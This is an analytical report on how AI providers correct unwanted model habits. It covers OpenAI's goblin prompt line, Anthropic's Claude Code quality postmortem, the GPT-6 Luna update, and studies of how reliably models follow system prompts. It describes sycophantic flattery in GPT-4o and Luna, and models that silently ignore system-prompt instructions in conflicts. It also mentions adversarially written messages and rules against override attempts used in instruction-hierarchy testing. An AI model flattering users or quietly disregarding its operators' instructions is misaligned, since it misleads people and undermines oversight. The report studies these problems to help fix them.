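The post's author took the lack of goblins as evidence against a cause in training from human ratings, and leaned towards thinking that coding personas sometimes bring the habit out. OpenAI instead attributed the habit to a reward signal in training. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the post quotes, had come closer to this explanation. He suspected that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference, though OpenAI's account doesn't mention raters.

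There was better evidence that the habit existed outside Codex. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, published a chart of creature words in the GPT models' responses and said it had not told GPT-5.5 to avoid them. The chart is a useful baseline, but nobody has published a matching count from Codex with the patch in place.

A researcher could use OpenAI's own command to run a good ablation. They would give GPT-5.5 the same few hundred coding tasks with the full instructions and with the goblin lines removed, then count the mentions of creatures in each set of answers. Since the rest of the prompt would be identical, any clear difference would be due to those lines. The researcher should also look for substitutes, such as "imp" or "critter", in case the model had replaced one whimsical word with another.

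### From goblins to harmful habits

PC Gamer called the prompt line a "band aid solution" and asked whether OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. OpenAI had done so for future models, but the criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the prompt line did not change that model's weights.

A harmful habit could spread in the same way. If a provider rewarded agreement in a single companion persona, it might later find the same habit in a model that gives medical advice. Withdrawing the persona would not fix that model. The provider would have to test for the habit without the persona's prompt and search for it in the data of any model already in training. The reward fault behind GPT-4o's sycophancy, by contrast, affected ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the start.

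Finding the cause would usually be much harder. OpenAI could search for a word, then check which reward signal preferred answers containing it. No single word identifies answers that mislead or encourage a delusion, so people or another model would have to judge each answer, and their mistakes would make the comparison less reliable. Filtering would also work less well, because any bad examples the judges missed would stay in the data for the next model to imitate.

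OpenAI could also wait because the habit caused little more than annoyance and jokes. It measured the goblin mentions in November, did little about them until March and released another model with the habit in April. The same timetable would be hard to defend for a model that gave dangerous advice, and a provider that found such a fault late in training would have to consider delaying the release.

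The patch may also make it harder to tell whether retraining has worked. If the instruction is effective, Codex will rarely mention goblins, even if the underlying model still tends to. OpenAI therefore has to test a new model without the instruction and count how often its answers mention goblins.

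## Corrections that lowered quality: Claude Code and GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI's goblin instruction did no known harm to Codex's work. A week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to make a wordy model write less, and the model got worse at coding. In October 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, that was meant to be briefer and less flattering, but it made more factual errors than the version it replaced.

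### A word limit for Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, wrote much more than Opus 4.6, which according to Anthropic made it smarter on hard problems. The company tried to reduce the wordiness through training, changes to how the product handles the model's thinking, and a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail."

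A tool call is a model's request for the harness to do something, such as open a file or run a test. Between calls, the model often writes down what it has found and what it will try next, and these notes stay in the conversation history, where it can use them later. Twenty-five words are enough for "The test fails because the date is in local time, so I'll check the parser", but not for comparing three possible causes. Anthropic hasn't explained how the limit lowered quality, but the loss of longer notes is a plausible cause, especially as the exception for tasks that need more detail covered only final responses.

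Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a decline. Running them longer would not have helped, because they did not include the one that later revealed the problem. Anthropic also says the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the line in an earlier draft of the prompt could have missed the effect. Staff were unlikely to notice the decline in their own work, because no single failure looks unusual if a tool that used to complete 70 tasks in 100 now completes 68.

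Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. OpenAI avoided this mistake by giving the goblin instruction only to GPT-5.5.

### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the harmful line through prompt ablation, as xAI had with Grok in July 2025. In this method, engineers run a set of tasks with the full prompt, then repeat the tasks with a different single line removed each time and compare the scores. If the score rises without a line, that line was probably harmful, unless the difference is due to chance.

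In April, Anthropic ran these ablations on a broader set of evaluations than it had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release, four days after introducing it.

A drop that small can easily be due to chance. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of coding tasks without the line and 67 percent with it. If engineers test each prompt on a different random set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) is about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the drop itself. The comparison is much more precise if engineers test both prompts on the same 500 tasks. If 5 percent of the tasks change from pass to fail when the line is added and 2 percent change from fail to pass, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the 3-point drop is about two and a half times as large.

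Testing many lines also produces false alarms. Testing fifty lines on ten evaluations requires 500 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 25 of them would look significant even if no line had any effect, and about half of those would suggest that a line lowered quality. Engineers can eliminate most false alarms by repeating the suspicious comparisons on new tasks.

Anthropic did not name the evaluation, give its uncertainty, or say whether 3 percent meant percentage points or a share of the earlier score. The drop is less likely to be due to chance because it was the same in two models, though the models may share weaknesses on the same tasks. Anthropic didn't need to be certain before acting, because removing the line by mistake would mainly have made answers longer.

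Removing lines one at a time can miss a fault when two lines have the same effect. Suppose one line limits the length of answers and another tells the model to be terse. If engineers delete only one, the model stays terse and its score stays low, so they would have to delete both to see the improvement. Testing every pair in a 50-line prompt takes 1,225 comparisons, versus 50 for single lines, so deleting related lines as a group is more practical.

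### Less reasoning by default

Prompt ablation could not have found the two other faults in Anthropic's postmortem, because neither was in the prompt.

| Fault | Dates in 2026 | Duration | Models | Affected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left on the default |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
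| Word limit | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions using the new prompt |

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic set the default to high when it introduced Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it used less of a customer's allowance. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a message inside the product.

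Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic kept the new default and tried to make the setting easier to find, with startup notices and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic changed the default back to high on 7 April. Opus 4.7 launched with an even higher default, "xhigh".

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in January, when it lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and kept these cuts when it restored the Extended setting the next day. Preferences about speed are easy to misread, because a user notices a delay immediately but may not discover a mistake in the code until days later.

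### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

The third fault came from a change meant to save money for people returning to old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for an edit are available to the model later. Anthropic also caches recently processed prompts, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the cached copy expires and the system has to process the whole history again.

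Anthropic planned to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, and keep the full history after that. But a bug made Claude Code remove it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

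The bug probably raised the cost Anthropic had wanted to reduce. Each removal changed the history, so the next request no longer matched the cached copy and the system had to process the history again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the complete product, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated changes, an internal-only experiment with message queues and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, also made it harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds.

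### How the faults hid one another

Undoing the faults took little time compared with the rest of the work. Anthropic spent more than a week of the bug's 15 days finding and confirming the cause. It removed the word-limit line as soon as the ablation showed a drop, but it hasn't said when during those four days the ablation began. The effort setting lasted 34 days because Anthropic, which knew what it had changed, spent the time deciding whether users would accept it.

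Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and removed the last of the three faults on 20 April. At least one fault was active on 41 of those 47 days. The lower effort setting and the bug that discarded reasoning overlapped for 12 days, so a complaint from that period could have had either cause or both. Anthropic restored the higher default effort on 7 April, but the bug continued for three more days. A user who resumed an old session on 8 April could reasonably have concluded that restoring the default had not helped.

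The word limit did not overlap with the other faults, but it arrived six days after the bug fix and on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users who found Claude Code worse that week could blame the new model or assume that the earlier problems had never ended.

Anthropic says the separate faults together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Hypothetically, if 2 percent of normal sessions led to a complaint and the bug raised the rate to 6 percent in the one session in ten that had been idle, the overall rate would rise only to 2.4 percent, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Engineers who looked at idle sessions separately would see that complaints had tripled, but somebody would first have to suspect that idleness mattered. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples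 with making it possible to identify the problems.

On 23 April, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which gave back some of the allowance they had lost, but any poor code that developers had accepted during those weeks was still in their projects.

### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also said it will continue the ablations, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. These measures would probably have caught the word limit, if the suite includes the evaluation that eventually revealed it.

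Anthropic also wants changes meant for one model to apply only to that model. It added guidance on this to its CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on the company's software. Following that guidance would have kept the word limit from applying to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. But guidance is easier to overlook than an automatic check, and Anthropic didn't mention one that blocks changes that don't name a target model.

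Anthropic will add more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that might reduce intelligence. By rolling out a change to randomly chosen users, Anthropic could detect fairly small losses. With 10,000 sessions on each version and a success rate near 70 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points, so a 3-point drop would be easy to distinguish from chance. But Anthropic would need a reliable measure of success in real sessions, where nobody marks the model's work as passed or failed.

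This rule also depends on engineers recognising which changes are risky. They would have known that lowering reasoning effort might reduce intelligence. But they regarded removing old reasoning as an efficiency improvement, and might have released a similar change without the extra precautions.

More Anthropic employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. This makes it less likely that an internal experiment will hide a fault, but it would not have been enough to catch the reasoning bug, because the display change had also suppressed that bug in most external command-line sessions.

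Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test was small, covering one bug that the company already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raised false alarms.

### The October update of GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Luna by releasing a new version of the model, so the correction could not be undone by removing a single line from a system prompt. Free users and Go subscribers began receiving GPT-6 Luna on 8 October 2026, a day after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT's other paying customers. On 29 October, OpenAI replaced it with a version meant to be more concise and less flattering.

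The update also reached people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers received it only as a fallback for when they run out of GPT-6 messages, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* Its benefits and side effects therefore mostly affected the people with the least choice of model.

OpenAI published test results the same day in an addendum to the model's system card, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists among recent updates. Infobae (2026) reported that the new version had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI charted these results but did not give the figures in the text.

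The addendum did give figures for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and MentalHealthBench, which covers mental-health situations. Average answers became about 12 percent shorter, falling from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and every reported health score fell:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 | 2.2 |
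| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | 4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | 1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | 0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | 3.05 |

### Whether the declines exceed noise

Infobae gives only one standard error, about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two measurements were independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.37 points, and the 95 percent interval for the 3.05-point fall is about 0.4 to 5.7 points. The decline is therefore probably real, but it could be slight or nearly twice as large as reported. If OpenAI gave both versions the same questions, it could probably narrow the interval by comparing them question by question.

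On the other tests, a fall of *d* points exceeds the usual 95 percent threshold if each version's standard error is below *d* / (1.96 × √2). That limit is 1.6 points for HealthBench Hard, 0.8 for the main HealthBench score, 0.6 for Consensus and only 0.3 for Professional, where the fall could easily be noise. If these tests had the same 0.97 standard error as MentalHealthBench, only the fall on HealthBench Hard would exceed the threshold. Their standard errors may differ, however, because the tests may differ in size.

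All five scores fell, which is further evidence that the update lowered quality. If the update had made no difference, the chance of five independent scores all falling would be 1 in 32, but the four HealthBench scores are probably related, so the real chance is higher. The same caution applies to the six measures of factual error, and without standard errors their agreement is weak evidence of the size of the decline. Together, the results make some loss of quality likely, and the numerical support is strongest for MentalHealthBench.

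Standard errors do not account for mistakes in how a company runs a test. On 22 September, OpenAI revised its HealthBench values for another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it had misconfigured the evaluations. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had also changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 percent within three hours on launch day, and reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. A setup error that affected both versions of Luna equally would largely cancel out in the comparison, but an error in only one version's test could create or hide a difference.

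The meaning of the factual results also depends on what OpenAI counted. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong, the error rate is 5 percent. Leaving out five of the correct claims raises the rate to 6.7 percent, although the model has made no new mistake. If OpenAI instead counted the share of answers with at least one error, an increase would be more worrying, because shorter answers offer fewer chances to be wrong and should have done better.

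### Less flattery at what cost

OpenAI's earlier updates suggest that changing a model's style can affect its accuracy but does not always reduce it. After OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant for sensitive conversations in October 2025, the model scored slightly lower on short factual questions. In August 2026, OpenAI released an update that gave ChatGPT a more consistent tone. OpenAI reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 62 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant in an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions. That update also introduced a more capable model, which may have made up for any harm from the change in style.

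Less flattery may be worth some loss of accuracy. Tom's Guide cites a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models sided with people on personal dilemmas 49 percent more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A provider that relied on users' ratings could therefore overlook the benefit of reducing flattery. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 similarly failed to reveal the harm of a more flattering model.

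According to Infobae, the AI site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update included no sample conversations or comparative results for flattery. Readers could see how far the health scores had fallen but not how much less the model flattered people, which made the tradeoff hard to judge.

Anthropic removed its word limit because of a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. OpenAI released the new Luna with health scores 2 to 16 percent lower than before, in relative terms. The tests and benefits differ, since flattery can reinforce a user's bad decision while a wordy coding tool mostly wastes time and money. But the comparison shows that correcting one habit is much harder in a model's weights than in its system prompt. Anthropic could delete a sentence and keep everything else about Opus 4.7, whereas restoring the 7 October version of Luna would also bring back its longer, more flattering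 answers.

OpenAI could still test whether brevity caused the decline by instructing the 7 October version to write answers as short as the new version's, then giving both versions the same health and factual questions. If the old version's scores fell by a similar amount, the shorter answers would explain most of the loss, and OpenAI could allow longer answers to medical questions. If its scores stayed high, OpenAI would have to look for the cause in the training.

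## Experiments on whether system-prompt instructions hold

A prompt patch works only if the model follows it. Researchers have tested how reliably models follow their system prompts, and the experiments address four questions that a provider could ask about any new line:

- Will the model follow it when a user asks for something incompatible?
- Will the model still follow it late in a long conversation?
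- Will the model follow it when the prompt contains dozens of other instructions?
- Will the model follow it when training has given it a strong habit of doing something else?

Most of the experiments test simple instructions, such as answering in French, because a program can check whether the model followed them. Flattery and false reassurance are much harder to score, so the results are only indirect evidence about patches like the one OpenAI gave GPT-4o.

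### How models learn to put the system prompt first

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message in the same input, and no separate software makes it obey the provider when the two conflict. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn in training to give the system prompt precedence, rather than developers programming this directly.

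The instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions above developer instructions, and developer instructions above user instructions. OpenAI researchers proposed the hierarchy in 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which adds the developer's instructions and puts text returned by tools last. The model should work down the ranking, at each step keeping only the acceptable answers that also satisfy the next role's instructions. If none do, it should ignore that role's instructions. For example, when a system prompt requires English and a user asks for a reply in French, the model should reply in English.

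To teach a model this rule, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction (such as including the word "kiwi") and a short program that checks the answer. A second model writes a lower-priority message designed to make the model being trained fail, tries it out and revises it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model being trained for answers that pass the check. Because the tasks are easy, a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong instruction, not that it lacked the ability. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, because otherwise the model could score well by refusing everything.

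This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attempts to the model's answers, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. But the training also lowered its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on typical ChatGPT questions from 71 to 66 percent, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Such training makes obedience more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model practises on a sample of conflicts and has to apply what it learned to new ones, and GPT-5-Mini still failed about one test in 17 after training. Grading with a program avoids disputes about scoring. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses text-processing tasks for the same reason, running code to produce a correct answer to each of two competing instructions. But this approach limits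 the training to instructions that a program can check, which excludes an instruction such as being honest with a distressed user.

Some models have learned little or no ranking of system prompts above user messages. According to Mu and colleagues, the published format for DeepSeek R1 puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without labeling it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) measured how much authority the system prompt adds in eight models with publicly available weights. The test gave each model two conflicting instructions, first with both in the user's message and then with one in the system prompt. Moving an instruction to the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B. Three others became less likely to follow it, with drops of 26 and 29 points for two Llama models. The last two hardly changed. A company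 that runs one of these models on its own servers should therefore check whether the system prompt is the best place for a patch.

### When a user asks for the opposite

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of conflict between instructions. They combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about Japan, with six pairs of contradictory requirements, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. For each task, they put each requirement in the system prompt once, with its opposite in the user's message, which made 1,200 combinations. A program checked which requirement the model had followed.

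The six models could follow these requirements one at a time, succeeding in 74.8 to 90.8 percent of cases. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt much less often, with averages from 9.6 percent for a small Qwen model to 45.8 percent for GPT-4o mini. The full GPT-4o averaged 40.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.9 percent. The models rarely mentioned the conflict, so a user or developer usually would not have learned from the answer that the model had ignored an instruction.

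These scores may understate how obedient the models were. An answer of seven sentences counts as a failure because it satisfies neither requirement, although it may be an attempt at a compromise. It is also natural for a model to let users choose the length of an answer. But Geng and colleagues worded some instructions strictly ("no other language is allowed"), and OpenAI's rules at the time gave the developer's instructions precedence.

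Newer models do much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompts and users, running each conflict five times on each configuration. On average, the configurations upheld the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6 percent, so the conflict itself probably accounts for most of the failures.

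The type of instruction made a large difference:

| What the system prompt restricts or requires | Average obedience in a conflict |
|---|---|
| Permitted topics and attitudes | 93.8% |
| How the model may use a permitted tool | 91.5% |
| Format and wording | 84.5% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% |

This suggests that patches telling a model to avoid a subject, as OpenAI's goblin instruction did, can work. Bans on tools were less reliable. The models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5 percent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 percent of the time. A provider that wants to stop a model from using tools should therefore disconnect them in the harness, which works whether or not the model obeys.

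The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their averages does not show exactly how much models have improved. Mu and colleagues created a set of tests that allows a closer comparison. They took 14 real system prompts from public collections of chatbots and wrote 239 user messages, some of which conflicted with the prompt. One prompt limited a chatbot to sales emails, and the user wanted an email asking Apple's chief executive how to cancel a subscription. GPT-4o declined, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Overall, GPT-4o passed 65.3 percent of the tests and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini passed 83.3 percent. When Guo and colleagues used the same tests in 2026, GPT-5-Mini passed 82 percent before the extra training and 89 percent after it.

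Even a score of 98.3 percent means 17 failures in every 1,000 conflicts. Conflicts are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark, where users ask for forbidden things by design. But they would be common with a patch against flattery, because many of the people it is meant to protect want the model to agree with them.

### Over a long conversation

McCauley and colleagues tested only one user message at a time. An instruction that works on the first message may still lose its effect later in the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this with an earlier generation of models in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*.

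Researchers made two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might have to answer only in French while the other had to be joyful. The researchers went back to each round, replaced the message with a test question and checked whether the chatbot still followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to adopt the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only infer from the messages.

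Li and colleagues suspected that the model was giving less attention to the prompt. As a model generates text, each of its attention heads (components that select relevant earlier text) divides its attention among everything written so far, in shares that add up to 100 percent. If the shares were equal, a 200-word system prompt's share would decline steadily from 20 percent in a 1,000-word conversation to 5 percent in a 4,000-word one. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA model, the prompt's share instead stayed roughly level during each answer and fell sharply at each new turn.

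Models followed the system prompt less as their attention to it fell, but the fall in attention may not have been the cause. Li and colleagues reported that artificially increasing attention to the system prompt made models follow it more consistently. Mu and colleagues saw little improvement when they tried the same technique on their own tests.

The decline has continued in newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work that found compliance fell as conversations got longer, across several model designs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of the field, gives figures from SEQUOR, a 2026 test of 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent when the model had one requirement to follow and by more than 38 percent when it had several.

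SEQUOR's most relevant result for providers is that when a requirement changed partway through a conversation, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before. A prompt patch may not produce even that temporary recovery, because the new wording goes at the start of the prompt, before all the earlier messages rather than after them.

*Drift No More?* (2025) disputes the idea that models keep drifting further from their instructions. In its experiments, the drift levelled off, and short reminders of the goal reduced it. These findings don't rule out a large early decline in obedience, since a model can settle at a level that is stable but too low.

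A conversation's content may matter as much as its length. Mu and colleagues filled the conversation history with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. GPT-4o passed 54.6 percent of these tests and o3-mini passed 81.5 percent. For a Llama model they had retrained, more examples made the test harder when spread over several turns, but not when all in one message. The model therefore seems to continue the pattern set by a series of earlier answers.

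A patch applied during a conversation has to overcome a similar pattern in the model's own earlier faulty answers. A provider could test for this by adding the patch to saved conversations where the fault has already appeared, much as Nicholls and colleagues gave one saved conversation to several models.

### Among many other instructions

Providers tend to add patches to prompts that are already long. Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 checkable rules in the real system prompts they collected. To test how many rules a model could follow, they took the prompt for a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that". The models followed a few rules fairly well, but every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number approached 20. The test involved no conflicting requests or long conversations.

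Part of the difficulty is that each added instruction gives a model another chance to fail. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed instructions given one at a time. The model included required keywords 98 percent of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95 percent of the time. It met requirements for bullet points 88 percent of the time, for paragraphs 87 percent and for sentences 73 percent. If failures were independent, the model would follow all five instructions together only 52 percent of the time.

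To separate the effect of the number of rules from differences in their difficulty, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of rules, each requiring it to replace one word with another. The experiment produced more than 640,000 replacements, each either right or wrong. The model made 95 percent of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only up to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. At 95 percent accuracy, the model would get everything right only about 15 percent of the time if each of 37 rules applied once and failures were independent.

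GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models can follow more rules. But other experiments in Kutomanov's review found limits in stronger models too:

| Experiment | Number of instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFScale (2025), 20 models | 500 required words in a business report | The best model included 68% |
| Eliav, five models | 80 rules | Almost no answer followed every rule |
| AgentIF (2025), instructions from real applications | Many, of different kinds | The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the sets |

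In IFScale, most errors were omissions, and with 150 to 200 instructions the models broke the later ones more often than the earlier ones. A model could therefore be more likely to miss a patch added at the end of a long list. However, the effect of position varies by model. Eliav found that some models followed rules better when the rules were in the system prompt, and others when they were in the user's message.

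A real system prompt is easier to follow than these lists in one respect, because most of its instructions are irrelevant to any single answer. The line about Trump in Claude's 17,000-word prompt, for example, has no bearing on a question about cooking. But each new patch can make the existing ones slightly less reliable, and the provider may not notice if it tests only the fault it has just fixed. Retesting all the earlier patches after each addition would reveal any decline and also show which patches the current model no longer needs.

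The results of such tests depend on the scoring method. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which an AI judge counted 65.7 percent of answers as following all ten, while a program that checked the same requirements counted 21.3 percent.

### Against a habit from training

A patch is most useful when it stops something the model does by default, so it often works against the model's training. Geng and colleagues measured such defaults by putting two contradictory requirements in the user's message, without saying which was more important. If a model follows the first requirement at rate *a* and the second at rate *b*, its bias is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*). A bias of 0 means no preference, and 0.5 means the model follows the first requirement three times as often as the second.

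Many of the biases were larger than 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, answers of at least five sentences to shorter ones, and omitting specified keywords to including them. Other preferences varied. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while the smaller Llama model favoured answers over 300 words. An instruction to be brief therefore matches one model's habits and conflicts with another's, which is a good reason to test a patch on each model that will receive it.

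When one requirement was in the system prompt, the same biases often overrode it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes a similar problem with instructions that contradict common practice in training. Models often used bullet points even when told that they must strictly avoid them.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has ignored an instruction or found the task too difficult. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two by giving small models the same input with two different instructions, one asking for the usual task and the other for a clearly defined alternative. If a model responds to the alternative instruction with the correct answer to the usual task, it can evidently do the usual task but has defaulted to it instead of following the instruction.

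The most direct evidence about real system prompts comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which reports an automated search for unintended habits that models picked up from their post-training data. The search tested Claude models both with and without the system prompts that Anthropic publishes. The prompts greatly reduced how often the habits appeared and how reliably they could be reproduced, but did "not solve these issues".

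The prompts may work because their detailed description of the intended behaviour helps the model choose it, or because extra text suppresses the habits whatever it says. A test with an unrelated prompt of the same length would help separate these effects. If the unrelated prompt worked almost as well, the provider could not credit any particular line with the improvement.

These results fit Musk's complaint that he could not get the Grok he wanted by rewriting its system prompt. They also suggest he was too pessimistic if he meant that prompts have little effect on habits learned in training.

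### What stronger wording and reminders can do

Short instructions have produced some large improvements. McCauley and colleagues wrote three versions of the same system instructions. The plain version stated the rule. The strengthened version added clauses that closed off ways around it and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. The last version also specified how the model should refuse. They tested all three on 99 scenarios in which the user directly asked the model to break the rule.

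| Model | Plain | Strengthened | With a specified refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The strengthened version reduced the average failure rate from 21.7 to 6.8 percent without retraining. In the last column, an answer also failed if it lacked the specified refusal, so the lower scores there don't necessarily mean that models broke the original rule more often. But they are a reason not to keep adding detail to a patch. A provider that needs the model to use an exact phrase may do better to insert it with ordinary software.

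Geng and colleagues got even larger gains by labelling the two requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and telling the model which to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience rose from 20.3 to 76.8 percent, and GPT-4o's from 47.0 to 71.4 percent. This method is less useful for a real patch, because the provider can label its own instructions but doesn't know in advance what the user will ask for.

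Repeating an instruction also helps. In a 2024 experiment that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow requirements given at different points in a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end increased the share they followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. In a 2026 experiment, models had to follow instructions about the form of their answers while solving other problems. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. The extra work hardly reduced compliance with prohibitions, which is encouraging because patches often take that form.

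Reminders may be the best way to make a patch last, since most of the large gains come from tests with a single message. The harness can add a reminder automatically before each answer, but this makes every request slightly longer, and the reminder can intrude when it is irrelevant. A harness could reduce these problems by adding the reminder only after a certain number of turns, or when a classifier detects its subject.

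Retraining can also make prompts more effective. With a safety policy in the system prompt, GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely in 6.6 percent of tests before the priority training described by Guo and colleagues and in 0.7 percent after it. A provider that does this training in advance should be able to rely more on an emergency instruction later. *DIAL* (2026) found a similar benefit from combining prompts with steering, which pushes a model towards a requested trait as it generates each part of an answer. When researchers gave the instruction only once, steering preserved the trait over several turns better than a prompt did. When they repeated it every turn, a prompt and steering together worked best.

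### Prompting and retraining against sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to patch than sentence length, because a flattering model may fail on several of the four questions at once. The user wants agreement, the conversation may be long, and the habit comes from training. *MONICA* (2025) divides proposed remedies into those that change a model's weights and those that don't, such as prompts.

The simplest prompts just forbid the behaviour. The baseline remedy in *SWAY* (2026) tells the model not to be sycophantic and adds, "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." OpenAI gave GPT-4o a similar instruction. Another approach, tested in the SYCON Bench benchmark, is to ask the model to take a third-person perspective. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), this can make models less likely to conform to the user's view, but only in some settings.

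*Beacon* (2025) tests which kinds of sycophantic answer each model prefers, then writes a prompt for that model to counter them. A model easily swayed by emotional language, for example, might be instructed to "ignore all user sentiment and focus solely on logical coherence". Such an instruction might improve answers to factual questions, but it would be a poor patch for a chatbot that talks to people in distress, who need the model to notice how they feel without endorsing false beliefs.

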